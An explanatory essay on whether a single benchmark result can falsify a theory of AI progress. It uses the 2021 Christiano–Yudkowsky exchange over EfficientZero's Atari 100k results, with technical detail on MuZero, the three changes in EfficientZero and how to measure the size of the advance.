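# Can a single benchmark result falsify a general theory of AI progress?

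## What does it mean to test a theory of AI progress with a benchmark?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be examination questions, programming problems, photographs to label or video games to play. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, scores from different years can be compared, so people who argue about how AI improves cite them as evidence. Some of these people hold a general theory, for example that progress is mostly steady, that it can come in leaps, or that it follows from the amount of computing power developers use.

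In a written exchange in November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, debated whether a single score can overturn a theory that broad. Yudkowsky said that the results of EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games from very little play, struck him, if true, as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of present-day AI. Christiano answered that the results did not falsify it.

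The previous best on a benchmark, which researchers usually call the "state of the art" (SoTA), is the highest score published before the result in question. It depends on how hard people have tried as well as on the technology they had. If nobody has tried very hard, the previous best will be low, and a competent team can beat it by a wide margin without having discovered much.

The trend is the pattern in the successive best scores. A trend line is a line or curve fitted through those scores and extended forward to estimate the next one. The horizontal axis usually shows calendar time, but it can show computing power instead. Suppose a developer trains a system with ten times the computing power of its predecessor. The new score may be far above the line drawn against time but exactly on the line drawn against computing power. People call a result a jump when it is well above a trend line,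 so whether a result counts as a jump can depend on which axis they use.

### Three theories of progress

Christiano (2018) argued for the gradual-progress view in *Takeoff speeds*. Futurists had long disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, would come as a breakthrough inside a small group or as a continuous acceleration. Christiano expected a continuous acceleration because he thought that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He also put the forecast in economic terms, predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

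In 2021 Christiano explained his reasoning with two rules of thumb. When many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, he is surprised to see giant jumps and doesn't expect most of the total progress to come from them. And when a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale, would be worth an enormous amount of money. He therefore expects more people to be working on it than worked on language models in 2021, which is why he expects the last stretch of progress to be mostly steady. He agreed that something like this assumption about how many people will be working on it is important to his view.

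Yudkowsky's sudden-progress view is that AI capability may leap when somebody finds a missing piece, possibly in a little-noticed line of work. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, he replied to *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage, objecting mainly to the step from "slightly worse" to "almost as large an effect". He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 insights a later system needs does not necessarily have 95% of the later system's ability. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals at the board game Go. By his account, it added only a little to existing techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. He also cited the chimpanzee, which has nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment.

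Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful, and that a quantity people work to improve directly tends to change smoothly even when other quantities jump. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a chimpanzee-like design produced a creature that could master far more domains, so such changes are possible. The history of one lineage seems weak evidence for a forecast about engineering, but Christiano's reply shows only why AI might develop differently, not that it will.

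Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Yudkowsky grants that some quantity is always continuous, since an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, there was a reactor that was almost critical. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the point with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. The yearly figures form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but the IQ is about 73 after six years and about 219 after seven. People who could tell only whether the AI was duller or cleverer than them would notice nothing for six years and then a leap in the seventh.

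The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more computation, data and model size will keep producing more capable systems. The essayist Gwern set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times as large as GPT-2. Prediction error had kept falling about as OpenAI had forecast, although many people, including Gwern, had expected the returns to size to diminish by then. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern argues that intelligence may need little more than simple learning algorithms, varied experience and a great deal of computing power. Critics reply that clever design matters more than size.

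Someone can accept the scaling hypothesis and still side with either Christiano or Yudkowsky about leaps, because the hypothesis combines a claim about error with a claim about abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the two in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* Their weak version is that a model's error on fresh data falls along a regular curve, a power law, as computing power grows. Their strong version is that new abilities emerge unpredictably as the error falls. They consider the weak version easy to test but not very interesting by itself, since few people care about the error except as a sign of ability. The strong version is more interesting, but they argue that nobody can falsify it as it stands, because its holders do not specify which abilities will appear or when.

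### Popper and the black swan

The use of "falsify" in these arguments comes from the twentieth-century philosopher of science Karl Popper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, much of his early work dealt with what he called the problem of demarcation, or how to tell science from everything else. He argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false.

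The standard illustration is the claim "All swans are white." Counting white swans can't prove it, because the next swan might be another colour. But a single black swan refutes it, because a universal claim covers every case. This inference needs no statistics and no judgement about how surprising the black swan was.

A black swan refutes "All swans are white" only if the observer is right that the bird is a swan and is naturally black. Pierre Duhem, W. V. Quine and Imre Lakatos built a larger difficulty on this sort of point, about the extra assumptions that go into any prediction. The argument also works only against the word "all". "Most swans are white" can still be true after someone finds a black swan. So can "Swans native to Europe are usually white", and a black swan in Western Australia, where black swans are native, is not even an exception to that claim.

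### One jump against three claims

How much a benchmark jump counts against a theory of progress depends on the same differences of wording. Suppose a benchmark has 500 chemistry problems, and the best scores in four successive years were 40%, 44%, 48% and 52%. At four points a year, the trend predicts 56% for the fifth year, but a new system scores 72%. That gain of 20 points is five times the usual one, and the trend would not have reached 72% for another four years. Assume for now that the score is correct.

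One example of an "always" claim is that no benchmark's best score ever rises in one year by more than twice its usual yearly gain. Twice the usual gain is eight points, and the score rose by twenty, so the claim is false even if every other benchmark moved exactly on trend. Weakening it to "hardly ever" would make it a different claim.

A "usually" claim might be that in nine cases out of ten, a benchmark's best score rises in a year by no more than twice its usual gain. The chemistry result does not contradict this claim, which allows one exception in ten. The result can only make the claim more or less probable, and how much depends a good deal on how the benchmark was chosen. If an observer chose it in advance, the jump had a 10% probability under the claim, and the result gives some support to a rival theorist who had put the probability at 30%. But suppose the observer was following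 twenty benchmarks and mentioned chemistry because it jumped. Under the claim, about two of the twenty should jump in any year, and if they move independently, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the observer was very likely to have a jump to report even if the claim is true.

Christiano raised much the same objection in his own defence. He said that anyone who counts the jumps against him should also count the many results that beat the previous best only modestly. He also argued that isolated events to which he would have given a 10% chance are weak evidence against him, unless the critic's own theory gave them a higher chance without doing worse at predicting the uneventful cases.

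The third kind of claim is "usually, under stated conditions". Such a claim might be that when at least five well-funded groups have competed on a benchmark for two years or more, the best score rises by no more than twice its usual gain in nine cases out of ten. To tell whether the chemistry score counts against this claim, someone has to find out who had been working on the problems. If the earlier scores all came from two graduate students, the condition fails and the jump is no evidence against the claim. If eight large companies had been competing for three years, the condition holds, and the jump counts against the claim just as it would against a "usually" claim with no conditions.

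Christiano's theory is of this conditional kind. He said his rules of thumb describe only what is "typically true." On his account, a jump is less likely when earlier progress was steadier and when more people had been aiming at that particular measure, and more likely when the new project put in more effort. Even in a crowded field, the probability never reaches zero.

Such a theory can be hard to falsify, because after a jump its holder can always claim that the field was less crowded than it had seemed. Whether a field counts as crowded depends largely on where one draws its boundary: two students may have worked on the chemistry benchmark while thousands of people worked on the language models that the students were testing. The claim is only as testable as its condition, so the number of people and the size of the budgets have to be established independently of the result, and preferably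 before it.

A single case can still count heavily against a conditional claim if its holder is so confident that "usually" means almost "always". Christiano roughly ranked areas of research from least to most crowded: EfficientZero's area, language models as of 2016, computer vision as of 2021, and, far beyond these, transformative AI. He said that for work approaching transformative AI, even one clear example of a big success from a neglected area would seriously challenge his whole outlook.

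Yudkowsky's position has a different logical form. His claim that capability *may* leap is closer to "There are black swans" than to a claim about all or most swans. One undoubted leap would establish it, and no number of years without one could refute it. But Christiano already agrees that leaps happen in uncrowded fields. They disagree about whether one is likely at the decisive point, on the way into AGI, and Yudkowsky said of EfficientZero only that his view allows the decisive line of work to be similarly neglected. He also expects world output to stay on its usual trend until AGI arrives. The two men therefore expect much the same graphs in most ordinary years, and very few benchmark results could distinguish their theories.

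Unlike the chemistry problems, a real result doesn't come with its facts stipulated. We first have to judge how big it is. A gain of twenty points can also be described as a fall in the error rate from 48% to 28%, or as four years of progress arriving early, and these descriptions don't sound equally impressive. We also have to check whether the system had seen some of the answers in training, and whether the result is relevant to the theory. Chemistry marks may have little to do with the abilities that a theory of AI progress is about, and Gwern remarked of GPT-3 that nothing in its raw scores on several standard benchmarks would have led a reader to expect what the model could write. Then we need to know what the theory's holder had predicted, before the score came out, about a field with that many people in it. If the prediction did fail, how far we should change our opinion depends on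 how much more likely the jump was under the rival theory, and it may not have been much more likely.

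## Why was EfficientZero said to falsify the gradual-progress view?

EfficientZero learns to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards (here, game points) and adjusts itself to earn more of them. This usually takes an enormous amount of play. DQN, an earlier DeepMind system, used 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours at normal speed. That hardly matters for a video game, because play is easy to simulate. Experience is harder to collect with a robot arm or in a hospital, so researchers care about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance.

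Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced EfficientZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* and tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits a system to 100,000 steps in each. At each step the system chooses an action, which the game repeats for four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of play. The human whose scores serve as the reference also had about two hours to get used to each game.

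Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

(system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Pong, random play scores −20.7, the human 14.6 and EfficientZero 20.1. EfficientZero's normalised score is therefore 40.8 / 35.3, or about 1.16: its margin over random play was about 16% larger than the human's.

Over the 26 games, EfficientZero's mean score was 194.3% of the human's and its median was 109.0%. It beat the human in 14 games. According to Ye and colleagues, it was the first system to outperform the human on either average with so little experience. (Part of their text still gives a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0%, which fit the percentages people were quoting in November 2021.) The previous best system, SPR, had a mean of 70.4% and a median of 41.5%. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues introduced it in *Data-Efficient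 Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020).

### How MuZero plans ahead

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero had the rules of chess and Go built in, so it could work out exactly which position would follow from any move. MuZero starts without the rules, so it learns a model of the game from experience and searches ahead in that model.

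MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. A representation network turns the last few frames into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates which actions look promising (the policy) and how much reward is still to come (the value). By applying the dynamics network repeatedly, MuZero can simulate several moves ahead without playing them in the real game.

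MuZero chooses among these lines by Monte Carlo tree search. In Atari, it runs 50 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions, favouring those with high estimated values so far and those it has rarely tried, and adds one new state to the end of the path. The estimated value of that state then updates the estimates for every action that led to it. After the last simulation, the number of times the search tried each first action is usually a better guide than the network's original prediction. MuZero uses these counts to choose its move and trains the policy to match them, so that later searches start from better predictions.

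MuZero's training compares only its predictions of reward, policy and value with their targets, so its hidden state doesn't have to resemble what is on the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues considered this an advantage because the model doesn't have to use capacity on details that are irrelevant to planning. MuZero plays extremely well with enough experience. After 20 billion frames, its median over 57 Atari games was about 2,041% of the human score. DeepMind also built MuZero Reanalyze, a version that needs less game experience because it repeats the search on old games with its latest networks to produce new training targets. Its median was 731% after 200 million frames, which is still 500 times as many frames as Atari 100k allows.

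### The three changes

When Ye and colleagues ran MuZero Reanalyze under the Atari 100k limit, its median score was 22.7%, little more than half of SPR's. They made three changes to the algorithm.

The most important is a consistency loss (a loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce). Suppose that the program is playing Pong and moves its paddle up. The dynamics network has predicted the hidden state after the move. The next frame arrives, and the representation network turns that frame into a hidden state too. If the model is good, the two states should agree. MuZero never compares them, but EfficientZero does, and it adjusts its networks to bring the predicted state closer to the one computed from the real frame. During training it does this for predictions up to five steps ahead. A reward is a single number, and in many games it is usually zero, whereas a hidden state contains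 at least a few hundred numbers. Each frame therefore gives the model much more to learn from. Leaving aside a small penalty on large network weights, the total loss is

L = L(reward) + λ₁ L(policy) + λ₂ L(value) + λ₃ L(consistency)

where λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.25 and λ₃ = 2. MuZero has no fourth term.

To find out what the consistency loss did, Ye and colleagues froze trained versions of the system and tried to redraw the screen from their hidden states. They could redraw the current frame well whether or not the system had trained with the loss. They could recover a basic picture from the predicted future states only if it had.

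The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix. MuZero predicts the reward for every frame separately, and its errors accumulate as it looks further ahead. Exact timing is hard to predict. If the ball in Pong is heading past a paddle that isn't moving, a player can tell that a point is about to be lost, but not on exactly which frame. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on a fixed set of Pong data. Frame-by-frame prediction fitted the training data better, but the summed prediction had a much smaller error five steps ahead on unseen data.

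The third change is a correction for stale data. To train its value estimates, MuZero needs a target for how much reward will follow from a given moment. It takes the rewards that it actually received over the next k steps and adds its own estimate of everything after that:

z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹uₖ₋₁ + γᵏvₖ

Here each u is a recorded reward, vₖ is the estimate for the state k steps later, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. An older, weaker version of the program chose the moves that earned the recorded rewards. With only two hours of play, the program has to reuse old records heavily, so its estimate of how well it will do partly reflects how well it used to play. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer rewards from older records. It uses five from fresh play and one fewer for every 30,000 training steps since then, with a minimum of one. It then runs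 a new search with its current networks, starting from the state after the last reward it used. In a test on the game Up'n Down, this reduced the average error of the targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

Ye and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove one component of a system to see how much worse it does. The scores below are human-normalised, so 1 is human level.

| System | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
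| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| SPR (previous best) | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| EfficientZero without summed rewards | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| EfficientZero without the stale-data correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |

Removing the consistency loss has a very large overall effect. The median falls from 1.090 to 0.340, which is below the previous best. Ye and colleagues say that the system did much worse in all the games without this loss, which is a slight exaggeration. In their detailed results, the system without it scored the same in Freeway and higher in four other games, including Alien.

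The consistency loss was also the least novel part of the system. SPR already trained a network to predict its own future hidden states, and Ye and colleagues say that their loss is quite similar. But SPR used the resulting states to choose actions directly, without a tree search. Much of EfficientZero's success therefore came from combining an idea from SPR with MuZero's search, though not all of it, since the median score roughly halves without the summed rewards. The ablations remove only one component at a time, so we can't tell from them what MuZero would have scored with only the consistency loss added.

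EfficientZero also took relatively little computing power to train. Training it on one game took four graphics processors about seven hours, whereas Ye and colleagues reported that MuZero had needed 64 of Google's specialised AI chips for twelve hours. So a small academic team, mostly at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, had apparently made a famous DeepMind system learn vastly faster, which is roughly what the start of a leap might look like on Yudkowsky's view.

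### Yudkowsky's claim

Christiano and Yudkowsky had been debating AI progress in writing for several weeks by then, with other researchers commenting. Yudkowsky had been watching for evidence for either side. On 19 October he posted a link that struck him as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. On 3 November he posted EfficientZero. If the result was true, it seemed to him to falsify Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI.

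Yudkowsky left most of the argument unstated, but it is easy to reconstruct. If progress today is gradual wherever people are trying hard, a small team shouldn't be able to get far ahead of a rich laboratory on a problem the laboratory has worked hard on. He said DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, and EfficientZero appeared to need only a tiny fraction of the experience that MuZero did. He also thought this kind of system was the central contemporary approach to AGI, so Christiano couldn't dismiss the result as peripheral.

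Yudkowsky's caveat was about the size of the leap. By his figures, MuZero had trained on 200 million frames and EfficientZero on 100,000, a ratio of 2,000 to one. (The 100,000 are steps of four frames each, so the ratio is 500 to one.) But MuZero had also reached a much higher level of play, so the fair comparison was with the number of frames it would have needed to reach EfficientZero's level, which Yudkowsky said he was having trouble finding. Ye and colleagues had compared the two systems only at the same small number of frames.

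Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was the first to question the size of the improvement. He had looked only at the paper's front page, which listed EfficientZero's mean and median scores as 170% and 180% better than the previous best, and this didn't seem like a huge leap to him. He then realised he had misread the percentages as 1.7 and 1.8 times the old scores, when they meant 2.7 and 2.8 times. He said this was a bigger deal but still didn't feel crazy.

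Yudkowsky thought these multiples meant almost nothing, just as the percentage drop in prediction error from GPT-2 to GPT-3 wouldn't tell you how far ahead GPT-3 was. He wanted to know how much more experience or computing power the previous best system would have needed to catch up, and he had emailed one of the authors to ask. Shah agreed that this was a reasonable measure but warned that it would be noisy, because learning curves in Atari often flatten out instead of rising steadily with more training.

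### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that the number of frames was the natural unit, but denied that the result falsified his view. He said it mattered whether DeepMind had tried to make MuZero good at learning from so little play, how fast scores had been rising since people took up the benchmark about two years earlier, and how much work had gone into it. Christiano also said that if Yudkowsky thought their views made starkly different predictions, he would be happy to state some in advance, including some about benchmarks.

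Yudkowsky found this frustrating. He asked whether a three-, five- or tenfold improvement would mean that Christiano's view didn't apply to the present world, or whether Christiano could still say that MuZero wasn't the real previous best or that nobody had worked hard on the benchmark for two years. Either way, he thought, the view had to "defy or excuse" the result. He also passed on a guess by Gwern, the essayist who wrote about the scaling hypothesis, that MuZero Reanalyze would have needed about four times the experience to match EfficientZero. The guess was a rough extrapolation from a graph, and nobody had tested it.

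The next morning, Christiano guessed that MuZero had been about twice as sample-efficient as the best system of a year earlier, which had perhaps been four times as efficient as the one before it. If EfficientZero added another factor of four, he didn't find that mind-blowing after the earlier gains. He suspected that Gwern's figure was too low, which would make the result "at least possibly surprising". But he said it was never going to be that surprising, because people had been working on the benchmark for only a few years and scores had been rising quickly throughout.

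He also pointed out that MuZero was the wrong baseline. The previous best was SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group and scored well ahead of MuZero on both averages. Much as the ablations suggest, Christiano said that EfficientZero combined SPR's better way of learning to predict the game with MuZero's better way of using predictions. He thought an academic would have expected good results from the combination but would have said that MuZero's search was hard to reimplement. On this account, EfficientZero beat a previous best that was low because nobody had yet bothered to do the laborious and fairly obvious work of combining the two.

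The explanation is plausible, but Christiano produced it after seeing the result, and he admitted that Yudkowsky might not trust such judgements in hindsight. He did say the result would have surprised him if DeepMind had put as much effort as Ye and colleagues into learning these games from little play and had failed to make significant progress. In that case, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of making big progress. Success against those odds would have been evidence against his view, but not a refutation. So how much the result counted against his view depended a good deal on what DeepMind had been trying to do.

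Richard Ngo, another participant, anticipated the objection that DeepMind seemed to believe both sample efficiency and Atari were important on the path to AGI. If progress is smooth because people work directly towards AGI, then DeepMind's neglect of something on that path would itself count against Christiano's model. Christiano replied that learning Atari in two hours was not a very interesting problem even for people who cared about sample efficiency, since it was mostly about learning to see the screen, had no economic relevance and was nothing like how humans learn such games. He put the chance that DeepMind agreed with him at about 50%.

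Ngo asked why, in that case, DeepMind had bothered to build Agent57, another Atari system, and to apply MuZero to the same games. Christiano answered that playing Atari well and learning it from almost no play were quite different problems, and that only two DeepMind blog posts in four years had been about Atari. Shah said DeepMind was so large and varied that at least some people working on relevant problems there would disagree with Christiano.

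### Complaints on both sides

By this point Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how to conduct the debate. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano spent too little time describing concrete possibilities, especially real ones, and explaining how they fitted his view. He said that whenever he tried to name an event Christiano should have strong opinions about, he heard that the present world was too unlike the future conditions Christiano had in mind. Christiano had indeed kept his most confident predictions for fields much closer to transformative AI.

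Yudkowsky also objected that the same excuse would discount evidence for Christiano's view. He had earlier posted a graph of benchmark records that might seem to favour gradual progress, but most of those benchmarks weren't highly profitable either. He argued that if Christiano's view made only weak predictions about EfficientZero because nobody stood to make money from it, then it made only weak predictions about those records too, and people shouldn't count them in its favour. Christiano replied only that most things people work hard on do improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance than continue the argument this way. This doesn't really answer the objection, because if low stakes excuse jumps on a benchmark, they also make smooth progress there weaker evidence for Christiano's view.

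Christiano complained that Yudkowsky treated the gradual-progress view as a rigid "scheme" that had to account for every event, while treating his own view as an ordinary spread of probabilities. He also asked how likely such jumps were on Yudkowsky's view, but Yudkowsky did not say. Christiano offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky chose, preferably in AI, and expected to do better in practically every category. Yudkowsky conceded that he had the same difficulty in naming a test of his own view, because on that view the future was mostly unpredictable, with a few rare exceptions.

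Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as a fairly strong bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had a similar outcome in mind and, like Christiano, thought nobody would make much money from it. Christiano still guessed that they would disagree about who built the best product and how, but neither turned this into a bet.

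Both complaints seem fair to me to the extent that each man partly admitted his fault, but one weakens the claim of 3 November more than the other.

 Anyone who calls a view falsified has to know what it predicted, and Yudkowsky was complaining that he couldn't tell.

### What DeepMind had been doing

Beth Barnes, another researcher in the discussion, provided evidence about DeepMind's efforts within a day. She had read the description of the consistency loss, and the idea seemed "super obvious" to her. People had been talking about it in about 2018, and she couldn't see why DeepMind hadn't already tried it. She asked a friend there and reported on 4 November that DeepMind had tried it before it was focusing on data efficiency, found that it didn't help when data was plentiful, and then apparently ignored it for a while.

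This is a second-hand report from an unnamed person, and it doesn't fit perfectly with Ye and colleagues' claim that the consistency loss speeds up training even with plenty of data. Still, it supports Christiano's guess that DeepMind had been working on a different problem and had not tried and failed to do what EfficientZero did.

Christiano had meanwhile found a new DeepMind paper on much the same method. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added several self-supervised losses, including SPR's, to MuZero Reanalyze. These losses take their targets from the observations themselves. Instead of Atari, they mainly used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically, so a system can be tested on levels it didn't train on. They trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames.

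Plain MuZero averaged 0.50 out of a possible 1 on the unseen levels, slightly better than the previous best. SPR's loss raised this to 0.64, and a contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell real future frames from unrelated ones, raised it to 0.63. With the contrastive loss, the system needed only a third of the data to match plain MuZero. But with only ten training levels, the extra losses barely helped, and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they didn't improve performance on unfamiliar tasks.

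Christiano thought DeepMind probably had the better algorithm and had published when it did because Ye and colleagues had published first. His explanation of the timing is speculation, but the paper makes it hard to argue that outsiders had found something DeepMind had missed. The two groups weren't entirely separate either, since Ankesh Anand, who co-wrote SPR, did this work while visiting DeepMind from Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

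The paper doesn't show that DeepMind could have matched EfficientZero on Atari 100k, where the limit is 400,000 frames rather than 30 million. It also complicates Christiano's claim that DeepMind didn't care. Anand and colleagues present data efficiency as one of their main results, so DeepMind did care about learning from less experience, even if it had little interest in this benchmark. Christiano wasn't sure that a similar unpublished result at DeepMind was more likely under his view than under Yudkowsky's. He found the whole situation "really boring" and nowhere near a falsification.

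### Fourfold or a hundredfold?

On 5 November Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, said he was confused. He had taken the original claim to mean EfficientZero was at least ten times as efficient as its predecessor, and perhaps hundreds of times. Then Yudkowsky had passed on Gwern's estimate that it was four times as efficient, Christiano had described a series of fourfold, twofold and fourfold gains, and Yudkowsky hadn't objected. Karnofsky had expected Yudkowsky to say that they should first settle whether the series was 4x, 2x, 4x or something more like 4x, 2x, 100x, and that he should withdraw the claim if it was the former. Karnofsky asked whether Yudkowsky really thought a fourfold gain would falsify Christiano's view.

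Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He had at first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold, and should have made it clearer that a fourfold gain was "less of a direct falsification". He still didn't know whether Gwern was right. The author he had emailed replied that the team hadn't measured this systematically, because running such systems for 200 million frames would take too much time and money.

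Karnofsky then asked how large a gain Yudkowsky's own view required. Yudkowsky said that a tenfold improvement could set off the kind of sudden change he had in mind, but that the number wasn't the main point. He was more worried about an innovation that made an impossible step possible but expensive, which might look like only a 20% improvement at first. If a modest benchmark gain can precede a catastrophe, it isn't strong evidence against his theory, but a large gain on Atari isn't strong evidence for it either.

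Karnofsky suggested they should at least agree that a fourfold gain on Atari wouldn't give anyone much reason to change their mind. Yudkowsky agreed, two days after his original claim. He said that fourfold over two years was the standard rate of software improvement, and that if that was the true figure, it "doesn't at all challenge Paul's view". His retraction was conditional because the fourfold figure was still a guess.

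When Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject three weeks later, on 26 November, Christiano argued that the episode had gone the way his view would suggest. The gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind turned out to have similar results, and it appeared not to have cared much about the benchmark. Christiano said that if only one of these had been true, he would have had to move towards Yudkowsky's view, so he should get some credit when at least two were.

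Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that Christiano's view had given the higher probability to what happened. He blamed himself partly for rushing in with exciting news, since the results that catch people's attention are disproportionately those that look bigger than they are, and authors tend to present their work in the more exciting way. He also attributed his mistake to his own model of AI, which allowed for such a leap and so gave him no technical reason to doubt the report. Christiano's model implied that the leap shouldn't happen, and it mostly hadn't. Yudkowsky added that they still had no good idea how much longer the older system would have needed to train to catch up. Christiano agreed the next day that the size of the gain was not obvious.

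## How large was the advance, and by which measure?

Ye and colleagues list the scores of earlier systems beside those of their own, EfficientZero, so readers can trace the short history of the Atari 100k benchmark. The first system, SimPLe, came with the benchmark in March 2019. It learned to predict a game's next frames as video and practised inside its own predictions. SPR followed in July 2020 and EfficientZero at the start of November 2021, each about sixteen months after the system before it.

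| Human-normalised score | SimPLe | SPR | EfficientZero | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.144 | 0.415 | 1.090 | ×2.9, or +0.27 | ×2.6, or +0.68 |
| Mean | 0.443 | 0.704 | 1.943 | ×1.6, or +0.26 | ×2.8, or +1.24 |

If we compare the medians by division, EfficientZero was on trend, or very slightly behind it. By subtraction, the second step was two and a half times as large as the first, which looks like a jump. The second step in the mean was larger by either method, and by subtraction it was nearly five times as large as the first.

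Dividing one score by another is the better comparison if scores grow by a steady percentage, and subtracting is better if they grow by a steady amount. Two steps are too few to tell which way these Atari scores grow. Division also exaggerates changes near zero. In the game Seaquest, EfficientZero roughly doubled SPR's normalised score, but only from 1.2% of the human level to 2.5%.

The size of the advance also depends on the starting point. In March 2020 a retuned version of an older algorithm, Rainbow, had a median of 0.204, and SPR doubled that within four months. A straight line through those two results would have reached 1.26 by November 2021, above EfficientZero's 1.09. Four months is a poor basis for a forecast, and sixteen months is only somewhat better.

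### What the averages hide

In Breakout, the human reference player scored 30.5 points and EfficientZero scored 414.1, which gives EfficientZero a normalised score of 14.3. Breakout alone accounts for about 28% of EfficientZero's mean over 26 games. Without it, EfficientZero's mean is 1.45 and SPR's is 0.71, so the ratio between them falls from 2.8 to 2.0. Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull together account for nearly three-fifths of EfficientZero's 26-game mean.

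The median is less sensitive to a single huge score, but it depends on very few games. With 26 games, it is halfway between the thirteenth and fourteenth best results, which for EfficientZero are Pong (1.16) and Q*bert (1.02). The next game down, Freeway, is at 0.74. Neither average shows that SPR scored higher than EfficientZero in nine of the games, including Frostbite, where SPR scored 1,821.5 points and EfficientZero scored 296.3.

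Christiano went through the results game by game in November 2021. He treated EfficientZero, SimPLe, and whichever of SPR and MuZero did better as three points equally spaced in time, and the publication dates suggest that this was about right. He judged that EfficientZero's gain was significant and faster than trend in about eight games. He suspected that its developers had thought hard about a few games with a large influence on the averages, though he had no direct evidence for this. He also said that the small number of games didn't count against the result being big progress.

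Ye and colleagues ran a second test, in which the ratio of scores has the opposite problem and makes the advance look small. It used three simulated control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 1,000. The previous best system, CURL, scored 582, 538 and 769, and EfficientZero scored 813, 952 and 942. The ratios are only 1.2 to 1.8 because the maximum score limits them. On the third task, for example, even a perfect score would be only 1.3 times CURL's. EfficientZero gained between 55% and 90% of the points that CURL had missed.

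### How much more experience would the old method have needed?

Both sides preferred to measure the advance by dividing the number of frames the old method would have needed to reach EfficientZero's level by the number EfficientZero used. This ratio means the same thing in every game, so a twentyfold lead in Breakout points can't dominate the result. It also has a practical meaning, since a robot arm would have to run four times as long if the old method needed four times the experience. Someone still has to choose between the mean and the median when setting the level the old method must reach.

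Karnofsky calculated an upper bound of 2,000 on the improvement by dividing 200 million frames by 100,000 steps, which mixes units. Those steps are 400,000 frames, so the bound should be 500. It is only an upper bound because MuZero Reanalyze ended up far above EfficientZero's level.

The figure of 500 also appears in Ye and colleagues' abstract, but there it comes from a comparison with DQN. After 200 million frames, DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on these games, so EfficientZero had a higher median but a lower mean. DQN was much older and its developers were not trying to save frames, so the comparison is a poor measure of progress since SPR.

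Gwern based his estimate of about fourfold on two mean scores he read off the chart on the paper's first page: about 50% of the human level for MuZero Reanalyze and about 190% for EfficientZero. He assumed that MuZero's score would keep rising in proportion to its experience, so it would need 190/50, or 3.8, times as much experience to match EfficientZero. He wrote this as a rise from 200,000 frames to 760,000. It should have been from 400,000 to about 1.5 million, but the ratio is the same.

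If score is proportional to experience, however, the ratio of frames equals the ratio of scores. Gwern's estimate is in effect a ratio of scores, which Yudkowsky had called almost meaningless only a few hours before he passed the estimate on. It adds information only if the learning curve really is a straight line, and learning curves usually flatten. The table shows how many times more experience each older system would have needed if its score grew more slowly. It uses Gwern's figures for MuZero and the published means for SPR.

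| If the score is proportional to | MuZero (score ratio 3.8) | SPR (score ratio 2.76) |
|---|---|---|
| experience | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| the square root of experience | 14 | 7.6 |
| the cube root of experience | 55 | 21 |

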